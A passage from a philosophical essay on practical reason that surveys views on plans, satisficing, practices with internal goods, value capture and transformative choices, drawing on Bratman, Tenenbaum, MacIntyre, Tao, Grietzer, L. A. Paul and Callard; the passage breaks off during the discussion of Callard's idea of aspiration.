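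Michael Bratman, an American philosopher, has done the most to explain why people should keep to their plans. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's 2018 book of the same name, Millgram sets out what Bratman thinks a plan requires. You need a special reason to drop a plan once you have adopted it. You can leave it sketchy at first, but you have to fill in the details in time, and it must fit your other plans and your beliefs. Bratman originally defended these rules by pointing out that people can't think about everything all the time. A student who plans to spend two hours revising doesn't have to keep considering whether to go to the cinema or the gym instead.

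Bratman recognised a weakness in this defence. If reconsidering would lead to a better choice on this occasion, someone who refuses to reconsider seems merely stubborn. He therefore added that people care about governing their own lives and that planning is part of how they do it. Millgram doubts that most people care about this very much, since they have children and take jobs under unpredictable bosses. A battalion commander who is only carrying out someone else's orders seems irrational if he can't plan, and for the same reason as anyone else.

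Mayr quotes Bratman on a self-torturer who has planned to stop at setting 25. When she gets there, Bratman says, she should ask what would happen if she abandoned the plan, and she may reasonably answer that she would slide all the way to 1,000. Tenenbaum asks why she should believe this, when she could stop at 26 or 30. Mayr replies that she doesn't need to believe it, because avoiding even a modest risk of endless agony is worth more than $100,000. If she were sure of stopping in time, she would not have needed a plan. This is a good defence of keeping the plan, but it depends on how far she trusts herself, so it doesn't show that everyone has to keep their plans.

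Tenenbaum also thinks plans are useful, though a perfectly rational person could do without them. A novelist who keeps taking the day off might decide to write 2,000 words a week, or to stay at home every Wednesday from nine until seven. Stricter policies are easier to follow, but they may keep her indoors on a beautiful day in March. He calls the ability to do enough without such policies "practical judgement". Procrastinators lack it, and he thinks they would find their work hard to manage even if they cared as much about next year as about today, because no single day off does any harm.

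Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, suspects that people need to be stricter with themselves than Tenenbaum's theory requires. Tenenbaum likes a Leonard Cohen song about a lover who is faithful, "give or take a night or two", and Paul observes that such people often take many more. The best way to lapse only occasionally may be to regard every lapse as wrong. Tenenbaum could recommend this as another policy for imperfect people, but then some of them would do better not to believe his theory while they are working.

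Tenenbaum also denies that intentions about the future need rules of their own. A baker can still be making a cake during a gap in the work, while he listens to the radio, and Tenenbaum sees no reason why such a gap couldn't come at the start. On his view, someone who intends to paint the fence next week is already painting it, in the sense that matters for rationality. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, imagines a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow and knows that she must register before the website closes, but doesn't intend to register. She is clearly irrational. Yet if she never does anything towards the race, there is no action for the gap to be part of.

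Tenenbaum points out that if the swimmer has turned down a party because of the race, she has already started. If she hasn't done even that, he suggests that the conflict may be between her beliefs, since she expects to swim and also expects not to register. Brunero's simpler remedy is to count intentions about the future as starting points alongside actions. Tenenbaum would then have to give up little except the claim that everything starts with action.

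Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, raises a similar doubt about policies, which Tenenbaum also regards as long actions with gaps. A man whose policy is to break up fights doesn't have to look for fights or start them to follow it. He can follow the policy for years without ever doing anything, but it is hard to say that someone is baking a cake if they never do anything to make it.

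### Why enough can be better than the most

"Satisficing" means settling for an option that is good enough. People usually defend it as a sensible compromise for those who lack the time or ability to find the best option. Tenenbaum thinks that even a perfectly rational person with unlimited time to think would have to settle for a good enough option. The man in the kitchen can't find the best combination of cake and radio because there isn't one. Whenever he stops listening, he could have listened for another second and still had a cake that was just as good.

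Andreou agrees that there may be no best option, but she thinks "good enough" is sometimes too little. Suppose the self-torturer considers it satisfactory to stay at setting 0 and great to stop at 20 with $2 million. Andreou thinks it would be irrational for her to stay at 0. When a person would prefer another option whichever one she chose, Andreou thinks she should choose one that falls squarely within the highest category available. She can therefore settle for a bad option if all of them are bad or terrible, but not for a merely satisfactory one if some are good.

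Tenenbaum accepts such categories within a single end. He might save up for a superb meal in Copenhagen, find that he can't afford it along with a new car and a comfortable retirement, and settle for an excellent Japanese restaurant near his house. If he can get an excellent car for the price of a fairly good one, he has to buy the excellent one, because it serves one end better and harms none of the others. But to call setting 20 great overall, the woman has to weigh money against pain, and he doubts that anything except the strength of her desires could determine how to weigh them. He thinks strength of desire has no place in a theory of instrumental rationality.

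Tenenbaum and Andreou may disagree less than they seem to. If the woman thinks that 20 would be great overall, Tenenbaum can treat this as a further end, like a football fan's decision that his children come before his team. At setting 0 she would then be failing to pursue that end. If she has no such overall opinion, Andreou's rule has no categories to apply to.

Tenenbaum and Andreou also disagree about waste. Larry can't decide between playing professional football and staying at home with his children, and he doesn't rank either above the other. He spends $200 on a ball and a net, changes his mind ten minutes later, and now needs a $200 DVD on how to be a stay-at-home father. Tenenbaum grants that this looks foolish but doesn't think Larry is irrational, unless he changes his mind so often that he runs short of money. Andreou thinks Larry plainly made a mistake, because he could have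 had the same life and $200 more. She seems right, because although the man with the radio had no best moment to miss, Larry could have avoided his loss without giving up anything he wanted.

Paul worries about people who lower their standards too easily. Someone who has taken on too much can make all his ends compatible by deciding to do everything badly, and Tenenbaum's principles allow this. In an extreme case that Tenenbaum discusses, a coward sets out to find the Holy Grail, hears about a ferocious rabbit on the road, and decides that she never wanted the Grail anyway. She has given up the end, so she isn't failing to take the means to it. Tenenbaum says she has a defect of will even though she does nothing irrational, and compares her to someone who holds a pen so oddly that he can't use a fountain pen and so never tries. This is a reasonable description, but it means a person can obey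 every principle in Tenenbaum's theory and still be bad at getting what she wants.

### Acting without knowing what will work

Expected utility theory is most useful when people don't know what their actions will lead to. Tenenbaum's basic rule, to take sufficient means, is of little help here because people often don't know of any. He responds that uncertainty changes what a person is doing. During the pandemic, he was arranging a trip to Rio de Janeiro when he realised that he no longer knew whether he could get there and back. From then on, he could only try to travel to Rio, which he regards as a different action.

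Bratman's video game example supports the distinction. A player wins by hitting either of two targets, but the game shuts down if she is about to hit both. She is unlikely to hit either, so it makes sense to aim at both at once. She can't rationally intend to hit both, because she knows that's impossible, but she can rationally try to hit each.

Other cases are harder for Tenenbaum. Paul points out that a runner trying to finish a marathon won't stay out all night beforehand. The runner's reason is that he wants to finish, and it would be odd for him to think instead about what counts as a proper attempt. Tenenbaum answers that trying, like building a house, can be done better or worse, and that doing it better makes success more likely.

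Brunero's example is the head of a philosophy department who wants permission to hire a logician. Blackmailing the dean would certainly work, but she refuses on principle and lobbies a committee instead. Tenenbaum can say that she is only trying to get the hire, and that lobbying is enough for that. Brunero then supposes that she has a phobia of the mathematics building, where a colleague has paperwork that would guarantee the hire. If she lobbies the committee because she won't go to the building, Tenenbaum's theory seems to excuse her as well. Tenenbaum accepts this if the visit would be so unpleasant that she has made avoiding the building one of her ends. If she thinks she ought to go and doesn't, she is weak-willed, and he admits misgivings about how his theory handles that.

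Mayr thinks Tenenbaum's theory lets people give up too easily. For example, a man on his way to see a friend at her office realises that she may be out. By the theory's principles, he can give up the visit even if she is probably there. Tenenbaum replies that instrumental rationality always lets people abandon an end, unless they need it for another end they still have, such as keeping up the friendship. That covers most real cases, but Mayr would expect the likelihood of finding her in to matter in its own right.

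Tenenbaum borrows from decision theory for weighing risks. He allows that people pursuing an end should choose the likelier means if all else is equal. For the woman going to her interview, that would be the taxi. But to weigh the fare against the risk of being late, she needs a settled view of how much each matters to her. If she has one, she can calculate expected utility as before. Tenenbaum thinks this works best for things like money and health, which are useful for almost any end and which people can rank fairly precisely. He also allows other ways of handling risk, including those permitted by the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

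He sees an advantage for his theory in a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In its usual form, people make two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing
- an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No one can do both and maximise expected utility. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 × the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 × the utility of $5 million, and the second implies the reverse. Tenenbaum thinks the pair of choices is perfectly rational. Someone who takes the certain million knows that she will get it, so she is making a million dollars. With any other option, she would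 only be trying to make money. Her attitude to risk governs what she tries to do and needn't apply to something she knows she can do.

This fits how many people feel about the certain million. But Mayr reports that many theorists see only a difference of degree between doing and trying, since nobody is ever completely certain of success. A person who takes the certain million would probably also take a 99.9999 per cent chance of it, and on Tenenbaum's account she would then only be trying.

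## Activities whose value lies in doing them well

If the man who ruined his cake by listening to the radio had only wanted a cake on the table by five o'clock, he could have bought one and heard the whole programme. The goal-based account treats every end as an outcome that people can value apart from how they reach it. An evening with an old friend doesn't seem to fit this account, because the conversation is part of what the two friends value, and they couldn't get the same result without it.

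In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished making from doing. A shipbuilder aims at a ship, which is separate from the work of building it. Someone who acts justly or bravely aims at no separate product, because acting well is itself the end. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), explains Aristotle's view by distinguishing internal from external means. A means is internal to an end if we can't properly describe the end without describing the means. A taxi is an external means to arriving on time, because we can describe arriving on time without mentioning taxis. Honesty is internal to Aristotle's good life, because being honest is part of living well. Benjamin Franklin also recommended honesty, but as an external means to happiness, by which he meant success, "prosperity in Philadelphia and ultimately in heaven". If honesty stopped leading to success, Franklin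 would have no further use for it.

### Activities without an endpoint

Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, asks instead whether an activity has an endpoint. Walking home is telic because it aims at getting home and is finished once you are there. Going for a walk is atelic because, although you can stop, you never reach a point where there is no more walking to do. Buying a house and proving a theorem are telic, while spending time with friends and studying philosophy are atelic. Setiya thinks Aristotle may have had this distinction in mind in a notoriously difficult passage of the *Metaphysics*, which observes that someone who is learning something hasn't yet learned it, whereas someone who is seeing has already seen. The distinction doesn't quite match the contrast between making and doing, because a brave rescue is a case of doing, yet it is over once the swimmer is safely ashore.

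Setiya uses the distinction to explain one kind of midlife crisis. A scientist believes that her research is worth doing for its own sake. She solves one problem after another, until one day the whole series seems empty. Each success removes something that gave her life a purpose, "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". John Stuart Mill, whose father had brought him up to reform the world, asked himself as a young man whether achieving all his reforms would make him happy, and had to answer no. Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic activities, which don't run out. For example, one can write an essay on Aristotle for the sake of studying him, rather than the reverse.

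Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, doubts that this would help, since a life of aimless walks and time with friends is also just one thing after another. The scientist can't simply turn her attention from the results to the process either. To enjoy working on a problem she has to take it seriously, which she can't do while believing that it makes no difference whether she solves it. An accountant who does complex mathematics to defraud pensioners won't redeem her life by concentrating on the mathematics. Setiya can answer that he never called results worthless. He accepts that finished projects may be valuable in themselves, though he is tempted to say that in an ideal life we could treat them purely as means. Kauppinen's objection counts mainly against that ideal.

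Kauppinen also thinks that many finished projects stay useful. A student who finishes her philosophy degree still has philosophy in her life, because the degree equips her for projects she couldn't have imagined before. Some activities have an aim but no endpoint. Lisa runs a shelter for abandoned dogs. Unlike a canal, which stays dug, the dogs need care every day, so somebody must take over when Lisa stops. Because her aim is distinct from the activity, she can do the work well or badly, whereas a person on an aimless walk already has what she wants just by walking.

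Lisa's work poses little problem for the goal-based account. She wants the dogs to be well on as many days as possible, which is an outcome spread over time. If a richer charity offered to look after them better, she would have a good reason to let it. An activity can therefore lack an endpoint and still be worth doing mainly for a result that someone else could produce, though a friendship is harder to hand over to someone else.

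### Goods that only participants can have

MacIntyre's best-known example is a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants sweets. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week, and another 50 cents' worth for each win. As long as the child plays only for sweets, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. In time, one hopes, the child will come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as a special kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. Cheating would then deprive the child of what they are playing for.

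Sweets, money and fame are external goods. People can always get them through other activities, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for everyone else. The internal goods of chess are available only to people who play chess or something very like it. Internal goods also tend to benefit everyone involved in the activity. When W. G. Grace found new ways to bat, he enriched cricket for other players too. MacIntyre calls an activity a practice if it is cooperative and complex, has internal goods, and has standards of excellence that people extend as they try to meet them. He counts football and farming as practices, but not throwing a ball skilfully or planting turnips.

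MacIntyre thinks that people can recognise internal goods only by taking part, so beginners can't yet see the goods that are supposed to attract them. Talbot Brewer's *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009) suggests how they get started. Tamar Schapiro's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains his idea of a "dialectical activity", whose value people can't fully grasp at first and come to understand by engaging in it. A student might take up philosophy with a vague sense that there is something good in it. Her first attempts make that sense a little clearer, which helps her do philosophy better, and as she improves, the sense becomes clearer still. Brewer thinks friendship, conversation and art work in the same way. He took the pattern from early Christian writers such as Gregory of Nyssa, who described a longing for God that always exceeds what the believer can comprehend.

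Brewer opposes the "world-making" conception of agency, which is close to the goal-based account. It implies that the point of every action comes from the state of affairs it is meant to bring about, so wanting to philosophise is wanting it to be the case that one philosophises. Brewer replies that what a philosophy student desires is philosophy. Her desire usually leads her to bring about a state of affairs in which she is philosophising, but that isn't what attracts her.

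Schapiro worries that in rejecting world-making, Brewer has also rejected action. Someone who loves philosophy will want to write a paper, and she fulfils that desire by writing it. If desires were only ways of appreciating things, it would be hard to see how anyone could fulfil one. Schapiro seems right about this, but much of Brewer's view survives, because the philosopher judges the ends she sets herself by an ideal of philosophy that no finished paper could fully realize.

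### Trying to win for the sake of the struggle

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which winning is what matters to the player, from striving play, in which people try hard to win without caring much whether they do. Striving players take up the goal of winning for the sake of pursuing it, whereas people usually take up means for the sake of ends. In Twister, for example, players tangle themselves up on a plastic mat, and the fun comes when they fall over, but falling is only funny if they were trying to stay up.

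Suppose a woman and her husband play a board game most evenings and are evenly matched. She finds a strategy guide that would let her beat him every time. If she cared most about winning, she would read it. She leaves it unread but still plays as hard as she can.

A Rationalist can say that a woman playing a game against her husband has an absorbing evening as her terminal goal and tries to win as a means to it. This is true, but she can't choose each move by that goal. If she did, she would let her husband catch up whenever he fell behind, and once he noticed, there would be no contest left to enjoy. The Rationalist can answer that a disposition to play to win systematically produces absorbing evenings. That seems a good answer, but it depends on judging her way of playing as a whole, because judging each move separately would favor easing off whenever she was ahead.

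A board game player drops the goal of winning when the evening ends, but other goals are harder to drop. Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, often a number, and the simplified version takes over. For example, a man buys a step counter to improve his health and ends up pacing his bedroom at midnight to reach 10,000 steps. A student who came to university out of curiosity starts choosing courses that will protect her average.

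If the man still wants to be healthy, the goal-based account explains his mistake well, because he is pursuing a poor stand-in for health. The account works less well if he has come to care about steps for their own sake, since he is then winning every day by his new values. He would have had a reason to avoid the step counter if he had foreseen this change, but a theory that takes his ends as given gives no grounds for criticizing him afterwards.

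### Promoting mathematics mathematically

A university that counts its mathematicians' papers could lead them to adopt the count as their goal. *What Is Good Mathematics?* (Tao, 2007) suggests that a better number would be hard to find. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, lists 21 things that "good mathematics" might mean, including solving a major problem, explaining a subject clearly, being rigorous, being beautiful and having good taste in questions, and he ends the list with "etc." He sees no obvious way to rank them all. A field can also go wrong by pursuing one or two of them at the expense of the rest. It might accumulate astounding conjectures that nobody can prove, or keep finding shorter proofs of old results without producing new results.

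Tao is struck that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. His main example centres on a conjecture by Paul Erdős and Pál Turán that any set taking up a lasting share of the whole numbers must contain evenly spaced runs of every length. (The numbers 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29 are a run of five.) Klaus Roth proved it for runs of three, and Endre Szemerédi for runs of any length. Szemerédi's proof relied on a way he found to approximate enormous networks by simple ones, which others later used on quite different problems. The proof was so intricate that Hillel Furstenberg looked for another, and he found one by treating the question as one about systems that change over time. His method then led to theorems that nobody knew how to prove by elementary means. Timothy Gowers later gave a proof that used Fourier analysis. Tao and Ben Green drew on several of these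 ideas to show that the prime numbers, which are too sparse for Szemerédi's theorem, also contain runs of every length.

Tao concludes that the best mathematics is part of a larger story that leads to more good mathematics. People can be sure of this only in hindsight, but he thinks mathematicians have some sense that a piece of work is "on to something". In *Living with reason*, Poole (1992) similarly argued that the desires behind creative and open-ended action follow the logic of a coherent story more than the logic of means and ends.

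Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), written largely with AI in mind, builds an account of human action on Tao's remarks. Its boldest claim is that rational people don't have goals. Instead, they fit their actions to practices, which Grietzer describes as networks of actions, dispositions, standards and resources that develop and promote themselves. Roth clearly wanted to prove something in particular, but Grietzer objects to the idea of a *final* goal that gives all the steps their point. If a heart-to-heart talk between friends is valuable only for what it produces, Grietzer asks, where in the friendship is the good that it produces? But friends also talk in order to become closer, so the talk isn't a mere ritual either.

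Grietzer sums up this way of acting as "promote *x* *x*-ingly". A mathematician who cares about the future of mathematics tries to improve it by doing good mathematics, though she could try other methods, just as someone who cares about kindness tries to spread it by being kind. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably turn to fraud. Grietzer thinks it works better for scientists to confine themselves to good research, and let their colleagues sort the promising ideas from the rest, than for each to force the field in the direction they believe is best.

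This can work only if doing the activity well tends to produce more of it done well, which Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition. Of the things a mathematician could do *as* mathematics, the most excellent must also be roughly the best at producing excellent mathematics later. Health is similar, since a tiger that is healthy now will probably be healthy in five minutes. The condition doesn't fully define health, because it is equally true of humans, and it doesn't fully define good mathematics either.

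It also has exceptions, as Grietzer's own example shows. A billionaire offers $100 billion for mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, an eminent mathematician, will do some long division by hand. The long division would be poor mathematics, but it would do more for the subject than any theorem. Lurie should obviously do it, and the goal-based account readily explains why. Someone who insisted on promoting mathematics only through excellent mathematics would have to refuse.

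Grietzer also thinks that practices change how we should reflect on our values. Suppose freedom reliably makes people healthier, richer and longer-lived. Many effective altruists would suspect that freedom matters only as a means to these things, and that valuing it separately counts the same good twice. Grietzer takes the connection as evidence that freedom is a real good in itself, because real goods tend to support each other. People who defend quantum physics often argue this way, citing the technology that came from it without meaning that the technology is its only value. But freedom would have the same good effects if it were merely useful, so the effects can't show which view is right. A better test would be whether people would still want to be free if it did nothing for their health or income.

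### Putting the manner into the outcome

A defender of the goal-based account can accept nearly all of this and claim that the account already covers it. Utility can be assigned to whole courses of events, including how a person acts. The child who has come to love chess might assign a utility of 10 to winning fairly, 4 to losing fairly and 1 to winning by cheating. With a 30 per cent chance of a fair win, playing fairly is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. Cheating is worth 1, even if it is certain to work and nobody will ever find out, so the same kind of calculation that favoured the taxi for the woman favours playing fairly for the child.

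We can describe any behaviour as maximising utility by assigning a utility of 1 to every course of events open to a person in which she acts as she actually would, and 0 to all the others. Philosophers call this kind of redescription "consequentializing", and Grietzer accepts that it is always possible.

Grietzer offers a formula for someone who promotes kindness kindly. It adds the kindness of what she does now to the total kindness she can expect of herself later, with a limit on each and a lower limit on the future. Say the present can count for up to 10 and the future for up to 3. Spending the evening with a sick uncle scores 8 now and 1 for the future. Ringing him instead and going to a class for hospice volunteers scores 7 and 3. Bullying a rival out of the last place on a better course scores 0 now and at most 3 for the future, however kind the course would make her. The call and the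 class have the highest total, so she chooses them, giving up a little kindness now for much more later, but she wouldn't be cruel to get it.

If the method works for everyone, though, nobody ever fails to win, and the slogan can't be used to criticise anybody. Even the man who sat singing in the burning hotel maximised a utility function that assigns 1 to sitting and singing. That would be awkward for Yudkowsky in particular, who complained about people who cling to a "ritual of cognition" while they keep losing. An investor who loses money on a textbook model could say that he values investing by the textbook and is therefore winning. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that the man wants money and is fooling himself. That answer is sensible, but it means that a Rationalist can write the manner of acting into someone's utility function only if that person really cares about it, as the child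 who loves chess does.

Grietzer answers that the rewritten utility function is unnatural. On Grietzer's definition, a person reasons as a consequentialist if the value she gives to a whole course of events depends very little on whether she performs the action she is considering, all else being equal. Someone who only wants a theorem proved hardly minds who proves it, but someone who wants to do mathematics well cares a great deal about what she does herself. Her utility function has to refer to good mathematics at every step, so it relies on a standard that only the practice of mathematics can supply.

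A utility function over whole courses of events also raises questions that no practitioner needs to answer. If Aristotle's philosophy was the best ever, should we fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece? Should a second copy count for less than the first, or a longer tradition for more than a shorter one? Grietzer thinks any answers would be arbitrary. A philosopher deciding what to write has to compare at most a few directions philosophy might take next.

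How much this matters depends on what the utility function is for. In a newsletter post, Setiya complained that philosophers treat people as "means-end machines". One reader replied that philosophers say only that we *ought* to be like that, because we would act that way on ideal reflection. Yudkowsky similarly uses expected utility to judge choices and doesn't expect people to calculate it. An unnatural formula could still be the correct standard for judging choices, even if nobody deliberates with it. Another reader observed that people in conversation choose their words by following norms of grammar and relevance, without working out what each word will achieve. A Rationalist could agree and add that following those norms is an excellent way to make oneself understood.

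But if the outcome is rewritten as "winning fairly", nobody can value it apart from how the child reaches it. The reply therefore keeps expected utility but gives up the assumption that ends can be separated from how people pursue them. It also weakens the arguments for consistent preferences. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, the professor who paid $60 to get back to her original contract can say that having it after three rounds of negotiation is a different outcome, and one she prefers.

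### Judging a practice from outside

People can also do terrible things well. Duelling had demanding standards and required courage, skill and keeping one's word. Each duel fought according to the code made the next challenge harder to refuse, so duelling seems to have met the condition that doing it well produces more of it. Grietzer offers that condition as necessary but not sufficient, and admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread themselves. But we then need another way to judge which practices deserve to spread.

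MacIntyre's claim that outsiders are incompetent judges applies only to internal goods. A mother whose son has died in a duel may not know whether he conducted himself correctly, but she doesn't need to know that to judge that duelling should stop. She can use a standard that doesn't come from duelling. She may count the dead, as a Rationalist would, or she may say that it is unjust to make a man risk his life to keep his good name.

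Tao says that a mathematical field's idea of good work should be open to debate by outside observers, because its own members may agree on a direction that leaves it unbalanced. Most of his examples of outside influence come from other branches of mathematics and neighbouring sciences, whose members share many of the same standards. They might notice that a field had become sterile, but they would be less likely to ask whether its funding should have gone to something else, such as hospitals.

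In MacIntyre's view, the most common threat to a practice comes from the institutions that support it. Chess needs clubs and medicine needs hospitals, and these have to deal in money, power and status. Over time, the people running a hospital may come to care more about its income than its patients. MacIntyre thinks that practices can resist this only if enough of the people in them are just, brave and honest. He accepts that a great violinist may lack these virtues, but thinks she depends on the virtues of others to keep music going.

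That defends a good practice against corruption, but it doesn't help with a bad one. In *After Virtue*, the book his article comes from, MacIntyre allowed that some practices might simply be evil, though he doubted that torture was a practice in his sense. He also held that an account of the virtues must go beyond practices and consider the shape of a whole life and a moral tradition. But a tradition might also be bad. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, readers of *After Virtue* could easily have concluded that nobody can appeal to anything beyond local traditions and practices, a conclusion that MacIntyre rejected in his next book.

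Grietzer hopes that qualities such as kindness, honesty and respect will keep practices from harming each other, because people can bring these qualities to everything they do. A kind mathematician won't ruin a colleague to advance her field, and kind people would probably not have fought many duels. But duellists also thought of honour as a quality that a gentleman should show in everything he did, and many would have said that it required them to fight.

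## Ends that are discovered or changed by acting

The child who plays chess for sweets may come to love the game without meaning to. Adults sometimes set out to change what they love, by taking classes in subjects that bore them or by having a child and expecting it to change what they care about. On the goal-based account, an agent has a settled end before she acts, and Yudkowsky advised people to leave their definition of winning alone. Both the account and the advice are hard to apply to someone trying to improve herself, because pursuing her goal will change the person who set it.

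### Working out what you want

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people discover their ends while acting. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he observed that people threw and shot before they had targets, which they later set up to make throwing and shooting more interesting. Suppose a woman takes up painting to produce a good likeness of her garden, and finds after a month that she cares more about colour. On Dewey's view, she needn't have failed at her first aim or wanted colour all along. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), he wrote that an aim is at first "a mere tentative sketch", and that people test it by trying to carry it out.

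Dewey also objected to valuing an end without considering the means. He cited a comic essay by Charles Lamb in which villagers first taste roast pork after a house burns down with the pigs inside, and keep burning down houses whenever they want more. Expected utility already accounts for this case, because a villager can subtract the value of his house from the value of his dinner, as the woman going to her interview subtracted the taxi fare.

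A Rationalist can say that the painter always wanted to make something beautiful, and has learned that colour achieves this better than likeness. Many changes of aim are probably like this. But if "something beautiful" meant very little to her before she painted, that goal can't have been her reason to prefer colour.

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for instance, doesn't ask whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), thought translators had made Aristotle's view sound too narrow, because the Greek phrase for "what contributes to" an end also covers working out what the end consists of. Someone who wants an interesting holiday, for example, usually knows how to book one but has difficulty deciding what would be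 interesting.

Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) explains how people make an end more specific. A man who wants to be a good father might decide that this means being home for supper on weekdays while his children are small. The narrower aim has to be a way of meeting the wider one and add detail about when, where or how. Several versions will pass this test, so Richardson thinks the man should choose the one that makes the most sense alongside his other commitments. He can't decide that a good father is whatever he already is, because that would clash with what he thinks of other fathers.

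The father cannot yet give each version a utility and pick the highest, as a decision theorist might suggest, because he is still trying to work out how much each version matters to him. The woman planning a holiday can imagine herself on a beach and see how she feels about it. This is harder for the father, because ten years of living by one version would probably change how he judged the others.

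### Choosing an experience that will change you

L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people can't rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. She starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary sees something red, she doesn't know what seeing red is like, so she can't know whether it will delight or frighten her. Paul thinks a childless woman is in the same position. If the value of having a child depends on what it is like, the woman can only guess at the utility to put into her calculation.

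There are rules for choosing when you don't know the probabilities, but they don't help her, because she would still need to know how bad the outcomes are. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can order the steak to avoid the worst possible meal because she knows what chewy, fishy seafood is like.

Having a child may teach a woman something she could learn only by having one, and may also change what she cares about most. L. A. Paul calls an experience that does both transformative. Her conclusion that such an experience cannot be chosen rationally applies only to people who choose by what it will be like for them, so someone who simply wants an heir can still choose rationally.

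Many philosophers doubt that future parents know so little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that people can learn something about parenthood by looking after a much younger sibling, and Nathaniel Sharadin's argument that graduate students already know what it is like to be short of money and sleep. L. A. Paul answers that if Harman learned enough that way, she had already had the transformative experience. This reply protects Paul's claim but means it is true of fewer people.

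Pettigrew gives a more general reply in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, arguing that people can be uncertain about their own utilities just as they can be uncertain about the weather. Suppose a man reads a survey of people like him, in which 70 per cent gave being a parent a utility of 100 and 30 per cent gave it 10. He gives staying childless 60. Having a child then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73 for him, so he should have one, and he can work this out without imagining parenthood.

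L. A. Paul objects that such a choice would not be authentic, because it rests on other people's experiences. Pettigrew answers that the man is using the survey answers to find out about himself, not deferring to the majority. He would stop relying on them if he learned that the respondents had completely different values from his in everything else. It is hard to see why ignoring their answers would be more authentic. Paul and Kieran Healy were also suspicious of people who ignore surveys. In a passage quoted in a blog post, *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), they say that someone who hears how dissatisfied many parents are, and tells herself that she will be different, is merely rationalising. The post itself maintains that people can make this choice rationally.

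He does have to decide which people are like him. In an example from Sarah Moss, half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who refuse an epidural do. A pregnant woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't simply assume that her chance of finding it miraculous is 50 per cent. The commuter had the same trouble with wet and dry mornings. Not knowing which group to use makes her estimate less reliable, but it doesn't show that she shouldn't make one.

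Changes in what people value are harder to deal with. Suppose a man cares more about his friends than about family life, and knows that adopting a child would reverse this. At present he gives adopting 40 and not adopting 60. If he adopts, he will come to give adopting 80. Pettigrew proposes that he judge each possible life by a weighted sum of what he thinks of it now and what he would think of it later. If he doesn't adopt, his values stay the same and that life scores 60 whatever the weights. The score for adopting depends on how much weight he gives his later self:

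- 30 per cent: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52
- 50 per cent: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60
- 70 per cent: 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 80 = 68

Pettigrew admits that his method doesn't specify which weights the man should use. If the man ignores any later self who disagrees with him, he will be unreasonably attached to the values he happens to have. But a left-wing voter surely needn't give much weight to the right-wing views she may hold at sixty. Nor can the man choose the weights by asking which values he would like to have, because he now approves of putting friends first but will approve of putting family first if he adopts.

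The sum also assumes that the father's 80 and the childless man's 60 are on the same scale. Pettigrew measures utilities by the gambles people would accept. If someone rates the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0, and thinks a third outcome is as good as a 75 per cent chance of the best and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third is worth 7.5. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that this method goes wrong when risk is part of what makes an experience worthwhile, as it is for mountaineers. A more basic difficulty is that the method only compares outcomes for one person at one time, so it doesn't show that the father's 10 is worth the same as the childless man's.

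Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before L. A. Paul, thought it would be arbitrary to favour either the old values or the new ones. She advised people to make big changes in small, reversible steps, such as living with someone before marrying them. This is sensible advice, but the self-torturer also moved in small steps. One of Randell's examples is a teacher who takes a job to help her pupils and risks picking up her colleagues' pessimism about them. The teacher might approve of each small adjustment as she made it and still become the kind of teacher she would once have despised.

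### Learning to love music

Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul mostly write as if people decide to change and the change then follows. The philosopher Agnes Callard rejects this assumption, according to *Aspiration*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine. She thinks people can work towards a new value over months or years, and that this work can be rational.

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, contrasts two changes in her own life. She was a vegetarian until she visited relatives in Hungary, who kept cooking meat for her. She already valued being a good guest, so she started eating meat and taught herself to enjoy it. She calls this self-cultivation, because she knew in advance what she would gain. In her early twenties she began a doctorate in classics, when she could have said only that she hoped for "a fulfilling life". She translated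 thousands of pages and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She calls this aspiration, because she was trying to learn what was good about classics.

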